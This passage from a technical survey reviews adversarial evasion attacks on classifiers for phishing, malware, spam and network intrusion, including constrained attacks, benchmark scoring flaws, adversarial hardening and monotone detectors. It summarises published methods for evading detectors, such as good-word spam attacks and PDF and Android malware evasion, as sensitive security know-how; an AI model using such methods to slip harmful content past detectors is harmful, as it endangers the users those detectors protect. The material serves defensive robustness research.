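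Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on a phishing dataset, using Boolean rules mined with a method from earlier work by Sheatsley and colleagues. Before projection, 77.7% of CaFA's vectors both obeyed the rules and fooled the model, and afterwards 87.6% did. For a tuned version of PGD, the figures were 3.3% and 67.1%. Sheatsley and colleagues had reported at most 60% and concluded that constraints make models considerably more robust. The later results suggest that much of this apparent robustness came from weak attacks.

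### Multipliers and diffusion models

A fixed penalty can be too small. Suppose that each dollar by which the instalment falls short of its correct value increases the model's loss by 2 and the penalty by 1. CPGD then gains by breaking the rule. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, avoid this with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool for constrained optimisation. Their attack, CAPX, gives each rule a multiplier λ and a weight ρ. If a vector breaks the rule by an amount v, the attack adds

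λv + ½ρv²

to a total that it tries to minimise. The total also includes the size of the perturbation and a similar term for failing to fool the model. CAPX alternates between changing the perturbation to lower the total and changing the multipliers to raise it. The multiplier of a broken rule therefore keeps growing until breaking the rule no longer pays. For an inequality a ≤ b, the method adds a slack variable φ ≥ 0 and requires a + φ = b, so that a vector comfortably within the limit doesn't count as breaking the rule. The separate weights also let an analyst enforce some rules more strictly than others.

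CAPX searches for a single perturbation that works for many vectors, and a variant finds a separate one for each vector. Nishad and colleagues report that its success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's, and that it ran at least 45 times faster.

A shared perturbation doesn't work for every rule. At 1% interest a month, reducing a loan by $1,000 lowers the instalment by $33.21 if the loan runs for 36 months but by $22.24 if it runs for 60, so no single change to the loan amount and instalment is right for both loans. The attack would have to leave these features unchanged or use the variant.

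Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate PGD steps with passes through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. Each pass removes noise from the vector in stages, making it more like the training data. After each stage, the method also moves the vector in the direction that reduces the total penalty fastest. The method works with non-linear rules and doesn't require retraining the model under attack.

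The method can fail if the starting vector is too far from real data. In a two-dimensional example, Dogoulis and colleagues show it stopping at a nearby local minimum instead of reaching the lowest point. Because the network learns what typical vectors look like, it may also steer the attack away from vectors that are unusual but possible.

### Missing rules and false rules

As with the hand-written limits on PDF keyword counts, a missing rule can make an attack look more successful than it could be in practice, and a false rule can make the model look safer than it is.

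Ben-Tov and colleagues measure both errors. *Completeness* is the share of real test rows that obey all the mined rules, so a low value reveals false rules. To measure *soundness*, they take rows that obey the mined rules, alter them to break a rule known to be correct, and count how many now violate the mined rules. A low value reveals missing rules. The table shows the results for data on a bank's clients.

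| Mined rules | Number | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean rules | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The Boolean rules accept nearly every real client but also nearly every impossible one. The largest set of denial constraints catches every altered row but rejects 86% of real clients. The chosen set still rejects more than a tenth of them, and the equivalent set for a census dataset rejects 15% of real people. An attack that respects these rules can never use the feature vectors of the real people they reject.

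The soundness figures also depend on rules, some of which are questionable. One of the four "known" rules for the bank data is true by definition: if the bank hasn't contacted a client before, the outcome of the previous contact is unknown. Another requires every student to be single and no older than 35, and a third requires every administrator to have a secondary education. A married student is unusual but possible, and 0.2% of the rows break the rule about students. A set of mined rules therefore gets credit for rejecting some people who could exist.

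Experts make similar mistakes. For the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues took each feature's limits from its lowest and highest values in the training set. A genuine applicant who earns more than anyone in that set would break a limit. Rules such as the instalment equation are much safer because they follow from how the feature was calculated.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to build real web pages from CaFA's vectors. They took 11 phishing sites that their model had detected and edited the addresses and HTML by hand to match the vectors. The best versions of the attack produced working, undetected pages for about 55% of the sites. Projecting onto the mined rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible. The miner had found coarse rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but had missed subtler relations between the proportions of different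 kinds of links. Eleven sites are too few for a precise comparison, but building pages is a more direct test than checking vectors against mined rules.

### How to count an invalid vector

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks on five datasets. Networks with almost the same ordinary accuracy differed widely under attack. For example, five designs detected 92.5% to 94.4% of phishing addresses without an attack, but only 8.9% to 58.0% with one.

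Simonetto and colleagues also report that testing with attacks that ignore the rules overestimates robustness. Their threat model assumes that the system checks each vector and rejects invalid ones, so the invalid vectors these attacks produce never reach the model. If nothing checked the vectors, the same attacks would succeed, and testing with CAA would overestimate robustness because CAA has fewer vectors to choose from. Among networks with ordinary training, resistance to unconstrained attacks did not predict resistance to constrained ones.

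CAA's scoring has a related weakness, because an attack that produces only invalid vectors counts as a failure. A high score may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search couldn't satisfy the rules. On a malware dataset with 24,222 features, all five designs kept at least 93% accuracy. *TabularBench* overstates this result by calling them completely robust, since in 2021 MOEVA had succeeded for 39.3% of malware samples against a random forest trained on the same dataset.

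Training the networks on attack examples often raised their scores, for example from 7.9% to 70.3% for TabTransformer on loans. These scores cover only the class the attacker wants to escape, such as phishing addresses. Because false alarms aren't counted, a model can raise its score by labelling more addresses as phishing, whether or not they are. Whether the training also helps against changes to real objects is a separate question.

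Silva and colleagues handle invalid vectors differently in AURORA. They tested a classifier of network connections with four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed the classifier's decision for 81.8% of 1,000 connections. But it treated the columns that encode the connection state as ordinary numbers, producing values as high as 247,739 where only 0 or 1 is valid. When they repaired the categories after the attack, the success rate fell to 42.9%.

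AURORA discounts an attack's results if its vectors are too far from the originals. The threshold, t, is 2 for each categorical feature, because switching categories changes two columns, plus the absolute median of each numerical feature. Here t was about 4. Let x be the amount by which the distance exceeds t, including an extra penalty for invalid categories. AURORA multiplies the attack's success rate by

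- 1 if x = 0;
- 1 − 0.9x/t if x is greater than 0 but no more than t;
- t / (20(x − t/2)) if x is greater than t.

The unrepaired vectors had a distance of about 147, so x was about 144 and the multiplier about 0.0014. This cut their rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. The repaired vectors were just within the threshold, so their rate stayed at 42.9%.

AURORA then averages three measures of damage and subtracts the result from 100 to get a robustness score. The classifier scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case under the unconstrained attacks, but 65 and 13 under the constrained ones. Silva and colleagues present the higher scores as an example of how a poor test can mislead a user. The discount helps make those scores misleading because it treats an invalid vector as evidence of robustness, when it isn't evidence either way.

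The constraints explain only part of the worst-case gap, because the constrained set also included A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, which changed 89.2% of decisions. Going by the results for the other attacks, the worst-case score would have been about 56 without A2PM, instead of 13. Choosing an attack suited to the data therefore made more difference here than repairing one designed for images.

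### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is trained on a huge number of synthetic tables before it is given any real one. The user then supplies labelled rows, called the context, along with the rows to classify, and the model classifies them without further training. Djilani and colleagues used CAA to attack two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The attacker knew the models' parameters and the context but could change only the row to be classified.

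On the loan data, TabPFNv2 kept 8.5% accuracy and TabICL 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for STG, the most robust specialised network. This comparison makes the foundation models look worse than they are, because the other four designs kept between 0% and 7.9% on the same dataset in the earlier tests of CAA.

Foundation models can also help an attacker. Djilani and colleagues found that attacks prepared on one often worked against random forests and XGBoost, and to a lesser extent against specialised neural networks. An attacker who can't see the target's parameters could therefore use a foundation model as a substitute, which needs little data and no training. As a defence, Djilani and colleagues gradually replaced rows of the context with attacked versions. On the loan data, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2% without changing the model's parameters. They couldn't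 repeat the experiments with CaFA because its mining algorithm can't handle datasets with so many constraints.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tests a newer version, TabPFN-2.5, along with TabICL and XGBoost, on network traffic. It trains a small neural network to imitate each model's probabilities and attacks that network with a simplified relative of CAPGD that has no rules relating features to one another. It then tries the resulting vectors on the real model. As a control, the study adds random noise of the same maximum size to each vector. The attack is more effective than the noise in most settings, so its success there depends on how the features are changed, not just on the maximum size of the change.

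## Whether robustness at one level holds at another

Defenders would like to test and harden their models with attacks on feature vectors, because attacks on real objects are slow to produce. Hardening means retraining a model on many attack examples so that it resists them. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues timed both kinds of attack on a Windows malware detector. Editing a real program took about 45 seconds per example, while PGD, which changes the vector, took 0.002 seconds.

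The argument for relying on vectors has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The set of vectors that the analyst allows, V, contains every vector that a real attacker can produce (her reachable set, R).
2. The model withstands every vector in V.
3. The model therefore withstands every attack that someone could actually carry out.

The reasoning is valid. It applies Pierazzi and colleagues' necessary condition to defence, and it holds even if V contains many impossible vectors. But in practice either premise can be false.

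### Whether the set covers every real attack

Analysts usually define V with a norm budget, which real attacks can easily exceed. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that a malware author can insert any amount of code that does nothing. This is a large change under any norm, but it takes the attacker almost no effort.

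Dependencies between features can also push a real object outside the budget. Suppose an analyst lets each feature of a network flow change by up to 20%. A flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. If the attacker sends 8 packets with 6,000 bytes instead, both numbers change by 20%, but the mean rises by 50%, to 750 bytes. The budget would exclude this flow even though she can send it. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) acknowledges the same effect in its experiments. Its budget limits the attack's initial changes, and calculated features can then change further when the attack makes them consistent with the other features.

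One improvement is to base the budget on what an attacker could plausibly do. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lets the attacker change only 42 features of a flow, such as the number, size and timing of the packets she sends. The budget applies on a logarithmic scale, so it limits the factor by which a feature can grow. The smallest budget, 0.05, lets her multiply a typical feature by 1.18. A budget of 0.2 allows a factor of about 1.9, which seems realistic for someone who controls her own sending rate. The study also tests a budget of 0.5, a factor of about 5, as a stress test.

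This is much easier to judge than a bare number, but it doesn't guarantee that the first premise holds. An attacker who can send ten times as many packets is still outside the set. The study also holds fixed whatever depends on the victim's replies, which an attacker can influence by making different requests.

### Whether the model withstands the whole set

Most studies test the second premise by searching V for a vector that evades the model. If the search fails, the model may be robust, or the search may be poor. For example, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) attacks XGBoost on a phishing dataset. It raises the budget in steps from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature and averages the model's accuracy over the steps.

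The XGBoost model's accuracy was 98.1% without an attack. It averaged 98.0% under the ZOO attack, which made the model look almost perfectly robust, but 36.2% under Square Attack with the same budget. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing each feature very slightly and measuring how the score changes. XGBoost's score comes from decision trees and changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so these tiny changes usually have no effect and give ZOO no direction to follow. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps made no difference. Square Attack tries larger random changes and keeps the ones that help.

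An attack can also do less damage when it is allowed to make larger changes. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, moved malicious network flows in a straight line towards the average harmless flow. They measured F1, a score out of 1 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.62 at 20% of the way, then rose back to 0.82 at 40%. An attacker who may go 40% of the way can stop at 20%, so 0.82 overstates the model's robustness at the larger budget. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) avoids this mistake by reporting the model's lowest score under any white-box attack at or below a given budget.

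*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also distinguishes the worst case from the measured result. Shrinking the allowed set can never increase the true worst-case risk, but a measured success rate depends on the attack used. Only a proof covering all of V, such as the formula for linear models with independent features, fully establishes the second premise.

### Hardening PDF detectors with vectors

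Tong and colleagues tested whether robustness at one level holds at another, using PDF malware detectors. They made two hardened versions of each detector, one using an attack on feature vectors and the other using EvadeML, which mutates real PDFs and checks in a sandbox that they still work. They then attacked both versions with EvadeML.

Xu and colleagues also attacked one of the detectors, SL2013, but called it Hidost. Tong and colleagues use that name for a later version, which merges paths with similar meanings in the file's tree of objects, leaving 961 features instead of 6,087. They also tested two versions of PDFrate with 135 features each. One uses the features' real values, and the other records only whether each value is zero. All four detectors were SVMs.

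Their attack on vectors looks for the x′ that minimises

f(x′) + λ × (squared ℓ2 distance between x and x′).

If the features are binary, the squared distance is the number of features changed, so with λ = 0.005 the attacker changes a feature whenever this lowers the score by more than 0.005. She considers one feature at a time, in random order, until no single change helps, and repeats this from several starting points. There is no fixed limit on how many features she can change, and no constraint links the value of one feature to that of another.

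To harden a detector, Tong and colleagues attacked the malicious training examples, added the resulting vectors to the training data with the label "malicious", and retrained the model. They repeated this until the attack found nothing new or they reached a set number of rounds. With EvadeML they used only 40 malicious PDFs to save time, and SL2013 needed ten rounds. The table shows the share of 100 other malicious PDFs for which EvadeML failed to find an evasive variant.

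| Detector | Before hardening | Hardened with vectors | Hardened with EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFrate, real values | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFrate, binary | 100% | 100% | no hardening needed |

The 16% in the first row is a corrected result. Xu and colleagues had reported that EvadeML evaded this detector with every file, but Tong and colleagues found that a bug had made EvadeML evaluate the wrong feature vectors.

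Hardening with vectors helped the first three detectors, but it left a large gap on SL2013 and Hidost. A defender who tested the hardened Hidost only on vectors might have thought it safe, but EvadeML would still have evaded it with 30% of the files. On real-valued PDFrate, hardening with vectors worked slightly better than hardening with real files, so realistic training examples aren't always necessary.

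Binary PDFrate resisted EvadeML without any hardening, which surprised Tong and colleagues. A likely reason is that many of EvadeML's successes came from raising counts, such as the number of fonts. If a detector records only whether a PDF has fonts, going from one font to 70 doesn't change the recorded value.

Hardening with vectors also reduced how much malware the detectors caught among ordinary files when the analyst set them to raise very few false alarms. Hardening with EvadeML had hardly any such effect.

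### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues then made one change to the attack on vectors by barring it from altering conserved features. These are features that an attacker can't change individually without stopping the object from doing what she wants. In a PDF that attacks through a script, the path leading to the script is an obvious candidate.

They found these features by experiment:

1. They deleted each object from a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in a sandbox. If the malware still worked, the corresponding feature was not conserved.
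2. They replaced each remaining candidate with an object from a harmless PDF and ran the file again. If the malware survived this, they dropped that feature too.
3. They pooled the results for many files. A feature dropped out if the files that could do without it outnumbered the files that needed it by at least three to one.

They also recorded which features disappeared together when they deleted an object, since removing one path can remove others below it. If the third step eliminated a feature, it also eliminated the features that depended on it.

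SL2013 had eight conserved features, Hidost seven and binary PDFrate four. Four of SL2013's eight lie on the path to the file's named scripts, three concern the action that runs when the file opens, and one leads to the pages. Nearly every harmless PDF also has pages, so a conserved feature isn't necessarily a sign of malware.

For the same reason, ordinary statistical methods don't find these features. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear model limited to eight of SL2013's features, only three of the features it used were conserved ones. The model didn't include all eight conserved features until it used 510 features in total. Statistical methods select features that separate malicious files from harmless ones in past data, and many of these reflect only the habits of malware authors, such as leaving out the author's name.

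Holding the conserved features fixed made hardening with vectors much more effective. The share of files that resisted EvadeML rose from 62% to 87% on SL2013 and from 70% to 100% on Hidost. Detectors hardened this way also did better on ordinary files than those hardened with unrestricted vectors.

Restricting the training attack must have improved the defence by changing what the model learned from its training examples. It can't have strengthened the guarantee, because a model that withstands every vector in V also withstands every vector in a smaller set inside V. In the toy PDF detector, an unrestricted attack could delete the script and produce (0, 1, 1), the same vector as a harmless file with one opening action and one font. Hardening would then teach the model to call this vector malicious. That would cause false alarms and teach the model little about real attacks, which keep the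 script. This explanation also fits the better results on ordinary files.

But the choice of features matters. Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the script-related features, as an expert probably would. On SL2013, 100% of files then resisted EvadeML, more than with all eight features fixed. On Hidost, only 53% did, fewer than with no features fixed. They don't explain this difference.

A detector that uses only conserved features is a poor substitute. It resisted EvadeML completely, but when set to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware. The method also works only for binary features, so Tong and colleagues could not apply it to real-valued PDFrate.

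Holding these features fixed can make the first premise false. The pooling step keeps some features that certain malicious files don't need, so an attacker with one of those files can produce vectors outside V. In these experiments, the better training examples seem to have mattered more than the lost coverage.

### Text, botnet traffic and Windows malware

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues asked the same question in three other settings, and got three different answers.

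For text, they hardened a language model on misspelled sentences and tested it on sentences in which the TextFooler attack had replaced words with synonyms. They regard the misspellings as unrealistic because a spelling checker removed 87% of the successful misspelling attacks, compared with 7% of the synonym attacks. The table shows how many of the attacked texts each model classified correctly.

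| Texts | Ordinary training | Hardened with misspellings | Hardened with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on misspellings helped much less than training on synonyms, and generating four times as many misspellings didn't close the gap. Training on one synonym attack also protected against another. But we can learn little about feature vectors from this experiment, because misspellings and synonym swaps both edit the text itself. The defender's mistake was to train on the wrong kind of input-level manipulation.

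The botnet experiment is closer to the argument about V and R. The defender hardened a neural network using PGD, an attack that ignored the relations between features. None of the vectors PGD produced satisfied the known constraints. The test used FENCE, a gradient attack that updates related features together. Before hardening, the network caught 0%, 85% and 71% of the attacked samples on three datasets. Afterwards it caught all of them. Hardening with FENCE gave the same protection but was worse for ordinary detection. On one dataset, a standard measure of how well the detector separates the two classes fell by 8 points, compared with about 1 point for PGD.

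The argument predicts this outcome. Both attacks had the same distance budget, so any vector that FENCE could produce was also available to PGD. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the result partly to the two attacks moving the vectors in similar directions. They also say the distances were similar, but FENCE moved the vectors about four times as far on two of the three datasets, so distance explains less.

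The perfect scores call for some caution because FENCE relies on gradients. On similar botnet data, the gradient attack CPGD failed completely, while the evolutionary attack MOEVA succeeded every time. FENCE also produces feature vectors, so nobody tested the hardened network on real traffic.

For Windows malware, the test attack edited real programs. Hardening with unrealistic feature vectors brought little or no benefit against it, however many the defender used. In feature space, those vectors had moved in different directions from the edited programs and not nearly as far.

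### Attacks that the defender did not train on

Hardening with realistic attacks looked safer in the experiments described so far, where the defender usually trained on the same attack that the test used, or a very similar one. Tong and colleagues also tested their hardened PDF detectors against five other attacks, and the ranking reversed.

One attack was MalGAN, in which a neural network learns which features to add to a malicious file. The detectors hardened with EvadeML in most cases caught none of its output, while those hardened on feature vectors with the conserved features held fixed caught all of it. Another attack exploited keywords that PDF readers recognise but PDFrate's feature extractor does not. The real-valued PDFrate hardened with EvadeML resisted this attack for only 30% of the files, while the one hardened on feature vectors resisted it for all of them. The binary version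 hardened with conserved features resisted it for 98%, even though the attack hid those features. A stronger version of Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry attack gave similar results.

EvadeML probably gave the defender too narrow a sample of attacks. It found ways to get 40 files past the detector, and the detector learned to block those ways. The attack on vectors could change any feature that wasn't fixed, so it exposed the model to more varied changes.

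The MalGAN result is the most dramatic but the least certain. Tong and colleagues never built PDFs from MalGAN's vectors. They count the attack as realisable because it only adds features, and an attacker could add the matching objects to a file. This is plausible, but one path in a PDF can require others, so some of the vectors may not correspond to any file.

The detectors hardened with feature vectors also had limits. Reverse mimicry, which inserts malicious code into harmless PDFs, could put the script on a path that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. Retraining on the same features can't help a model detect what its extractor leaves out, and Tong and colleagues suspect that detectors of this kind may be inherently difficult to harden.

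### Capabilities and strategies

McFadden and colleagues, who developed the Android attack REPLICANT, distinguish an attacker's *capability set*, the modifications she can make while keeping the malware working, from her *strategy*, which is how she chooses among them. An unfamiliar attack can be new in either respect. If a paper introduces a new capability set and a new strategy together, readers can't tell which of them made the attack successful.

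An attacker's capabilities determine which vectors she can reach, so a defender who underestimates them gets the first premise wrong. Her strategy determines which of those vectors she finds, so a defender who tests against a poor strategy may wrongly believe the second premise.

McFadden and colleagues isolated the effect of strategy by giving every attack the same collection of code fragments from harmless apps. They tested 1,764 combinations of a target detector and a substitute on which the attacker could practise. With at most 20 queries per app, REPLICANT, which uses reinforcement learning, evaded detection for 78.8% of the malware. The best earlier Android attack, the greedy method of Pierazzi and colleagues, did so for 65.2%. Several earlier attacks adapted from Windows malware also use reinforcement learning, and the best of them came within 5.6 percentage points of REPLICANT. Choosing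 fragments at random evaded detection for 59.4%, so most of the success came from the fragments, and the learned strategy added about 19 percentage points.

Attack strategy mattered more for hardening. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven detectors over 15 rounds, either with the greedy attack or with REPLICANT, and then attacked each version with both. These attackers had full access to the detector. The table shows the attacks' average success rate.

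| Hardened with | Greedy attack succeeds | REPLICANT succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The random forest is the clearest example of how misleading a single search can be. After the forest was hardened with the greedy attack, that attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT succeeded 77.4% of the time with the same fragments. The greedy attack makes the choice that looks best at each step, so the defender sees few different routes. REPLICANT tries many routes while it learns, and the defender collects all the successful ones.

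The averages hide some failures. The greedy attack still succeeded against one neural network, HCC, 51.2% of the time after hardening with REPLICANT. Hardening also lowered the average F1 on ordinary apps in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100.

To test the effect of new capabilities, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half of the fragments, then gave the attacker the other half in steps. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had only the fragments used in hardening, and 91.3% of the time when she had all of them. Its success rate was higher throughout against detectors hardened with the greedy attack, rising from 49.5% to 96.1%.

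All the vectors used in this hardening came from changes that the attacker could supposedly make, so they were realistic in the usual sense, but V was smaller than R. Although training on too large a set can reduce accuracy, too small a set leaves the detector open to attacks that the defender has never considered. Realistic training examples protect the detector only if they cover enough of what an attacker might do, which is hard to ensure because a defender rarely knows which tools attackers will have next year.

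Ordinary updates can also undo hardening. Apps and malware change over time, so defenders retrain their detectors on new samples. Averaged over three years, REPLICANT succeeded 0.1% of the time against hardened detectors that received no updates, but 19.4% of the time against those updated monthly. Adding a round of hardening to each update kept REPLICANT's success rate at 0.6%, and the detectors performed almost the same on ordinary apps as they did with updates alone. The attacker in this test learned nothing new during the three years, so a real one would probably do better.

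McFadden and colleagues calculated these results from the recorded effect of each fragment on the features. This is much faster than building every app, and more realistic than changing features freely. But the results depend on the fragments working as expected, and Scano and colleagues report that transplanted code often breaks Android apps.

### The disagreement in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much tests on feature vectors are worth. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, defend such tests as a standard way to measure a model's robustness separately from the difficulty of altering packets, though they acknowledge that some of their vectors may not correspond to real traffic. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* describes its attacker as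 "deliberately abstract". This attacker changes combinations of 128 measurements, some of which, such as a relay's status, can't take fractional values. The paper presents the attack as a way to set an upper bound on what a real attacker could do.

Others regard the results as unrealistic. Ennaji and colleagues write that the success rates of attacks on vectors "systematically overestimate realisable ones", and attribute this to side-effect features. McFadden and colleagues consider such attacks unsuitable for producing evasive malware, because a change to the vector may not correspond to any working app.

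A test on feature vectors gives an upper bound on the success of real attacks if the set of vectors includes every real attack and the search finds the best attack in that set. Suppose the best possible attack on real objects would succeed 50% of the time, and the best possible attack on a larger set of vectors would succeed 80% of the time. The 80% is then an upper bound on the 50%. But a study measures only what its own search achieves. A good search might succeed 70% of the time, which overestimates the real danger, while a poor one might succeed 30% of the time, which underestimates it. If the set leaves out some real attacks, even the best possible search could give too low a figure.

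Some authors also get the direction of the bound wrong. Atif and Ali call their results an upper bound on robustness because an attacker may be unable to produce some of the altered flows. That problem alone would make the results a *lower* bound, since a real attacker would do less damage than the test. Rajhans and Khawarev make the same mistake when they describe their robustness values as upper bounds on how difficult a realistic attack would be. Both studies could still overstate robustness, because a better search might find more evasions. These two sources of error work in opposite directions, so neither study gives a bound on what real attackers can do.

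Raj and colleagues use "upper bound" mainly to describe the attacker's knowledge. They argue that a model that withstands an attacker with full access will also withstand one with less. This holds for the best possible attacks, but not necessarily for the ones researchers run. Rajhans and Khawarev, for example, found that PGD with the usual small steps did less damage to a neural network than a simpler attack that takes a single large step, although both had full access to the model.

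Tests on feature vectors often overestimate an attack's success, but Ennaji and colleagues go too far in saying they do so systematically. When Šrndić and Laskov changed PDFrate's ten most important features, the attack worked on vectors but failed on files. Vector tests can also underestimate success. Hidost's designers found almost no danger when they tested it on vectors, but EvadeML, which modifies files, later evaded it easily. Changing a file can have side effects on other features that help the attacker, and some real attacks fall outside the set of changes the analyst considered.

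The dispute matters in practice because defenders use these tests to choose between models. Raj and colleagues compared a random forest with a neural network on network traffic. Without an attack, the forest was more accurate, at 99.98%, but its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points when the attacker could change every feature by 0.01 standard deviations. The neural network still classified 95.5% of the traffic correctly, so they recommend the neural network for computer networks that face such attackers. The test even favoured the forest in one respect, because the attacker could only attack it with vectors prepared against the neural network.

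However, one of the 30 features in that study is an arbitrary number that stands for each flow's identifier, and the attack as described shifts it slightly, like any other feature. If the forest relied on that number, part of its collapse came from a change that no attacker could make by sending different packets. Repeating the test with such features held fixed would show whether the neural network is still the better choice.

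## Attackers who can only add, and classifiers that withstand them

A spammer can't delete the sales pitch from her message, but she can surround it with other text. Adding words that are common in legitimate email is called a good-word attack. Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005).

As in *Adversarial Learning*, the targets were a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter trained on Hotmail messages. Both filters add up word weights. Words typical of legitimate email have negative weights, so adding enough of them can offset the positive weights in any spam message. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the previously blocked spam through.

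| What the spammer could do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public collections of text | 112 words | 149 words |
| Send about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Send about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The first row overstates the spammer's likely success, because it gives the result for the best of four word lists against each filter. The best list for one filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer who couldn't test her messages wouldn't know which to use. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already used so many of them.

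The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often on attacked messages. This worked in their tests, but the simulated spammer kept using the same word lists. A defender can avoid having to retrain against each new word list by building a model in which added words never help the spammer.

### What additions do to a feature vector

Malware authors often add content for the same reason spammers do: removing something could break the program. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, note that nine out of ten studies of PDF evasion in one survey assumed an attacker who only adds. They argue that an attacker has no reason to try anything harder while additions work.

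Suppose each feature is 1 if the object contains a certain component and 0 if it doesn't. Additions can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0, so every transformation T available to this attacker satisfies

φ(z) ≤ φ(T(z)),

where ≤ means that no feature on the left is larger than the same feature on the right. The analyst can then let V contain every vector x′ with x′ ≥ x. This is a product set, and it probably includes many vectors that no real object has. But it also includes every vector the attacker can reach, and the analyst doesn't need to know how the features depend on one another.

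Raw counts follow the same rule, because adding a font can't reduce the number of fonts, but averages and ratios can fall when something is added. For example, adding 10 packets of 100 bytes each to a network flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes lowers its mean packet size from 500 bytes to 300. Similarly, if a histogram records the share of each byte value in a file, adding other bytes lowers a given value's share. Features that record an absence, such as "contains no fonts", also break the rule.

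### Monotone classifiers

A classifier is monotone if raising any feature never lowers its score:

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If a monotone detector flags a file, it also flags every version of that file that an attacker can make by adding to it. The proof takes three lines:

1. T only adds content, so φ(z) ≤ φ(T(z)).
2. f is monotone, so f(φ(z)) ≤ f(φ(T(z))).
3. The detector flagged z, so f(φ(z)) ≥ 0, and therefore f(φ(T(z))) ≥ 0.

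The proof holds however much the attacker adds, even if she knows the model. It also covers side-effect features, as long as they also can only increase. Searching V for an evasive vector is unnecessary because the original file's vector has the lowest score in V.

A linear model is monotone if none of its weights is negative. In the toy PDF detector, fonts have a weight of −0.5. Changing this to 0 gives

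f(x) = 1.5x₁ + 1.0x₂ − 1.0,

where x₁ counts scripts and x₂ counts actions that run on opening. The malicious file with one of each now scores 1.5, however many fonts the attacker adds.

### Must a robust detector be monotone?

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, extend the result to any set of transformations, M. They call a detector robust if no sequence of transformations from M can change its verdict from malicious to harmless. The proof above still works if f is monotone and no transformation in M lowers a feature's value.

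They also prove the converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone function of reprocessed features. The reprocessing is essential because a robust detector may not be monotone in its original features. For example, a detector might lower the score of programs signed by a trusted company, whose signature attackers can't obtain. This detector isn't monotone in the feature "signed", but it may still be robust. It becomes monotone if the feature instead records the absence of the signature.

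The converse is almost immediate for verdicts. Suppose the only new feature is the detector's own verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. Robustness means that the attacker can't lower this feature, and the monotone function returns it unchanged. The result guarantees that suitable features exist, but it doesn't help a designer find them without already having a robust detector.

Gimenez and colleagues order vectors by score in their proof, which requires more than their definition of robustness. If the threshold is 0 and an addition lowers a score from 5 to 3, the verdict doesn't change, but the score has fallen. The proof works only if additions never lower the score, unless one applies it to verdicts instead.

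### What the guarantee costs

A monotone detector can't treat anything an attacker could add as evidence that a file is harmless. In the toy example, removing the negative weight raises the score of a harmless form with one script and four fonts from −1.5 to 0.5, so the detector flags it. The defender could raise the threshold, but would then miss malicious files that contain only a script. No choice of weights solves this, because a monotone detector must score the form at least as high as a malicious file whose contents it includes.

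Fleshman and colleagues tested spam filters without negative weights on two collections of email. Adding seven words to each message in the first collection, or four in the second, got all the spam past an ordinary filter. The filters without negative weights stopped the attack completely, but accuracy on unaltered email fell from 96.5% to 82.6% in the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% in the second.

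Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotone detector for Windows programs. They asked of each kind of feature whether an attacker could cheaply raise it, lower it or both. They dropped features that she could easily move either way, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and recoded others:

- A count of file operations became a series of yes-or-no features, such as "opened at least 32 files".
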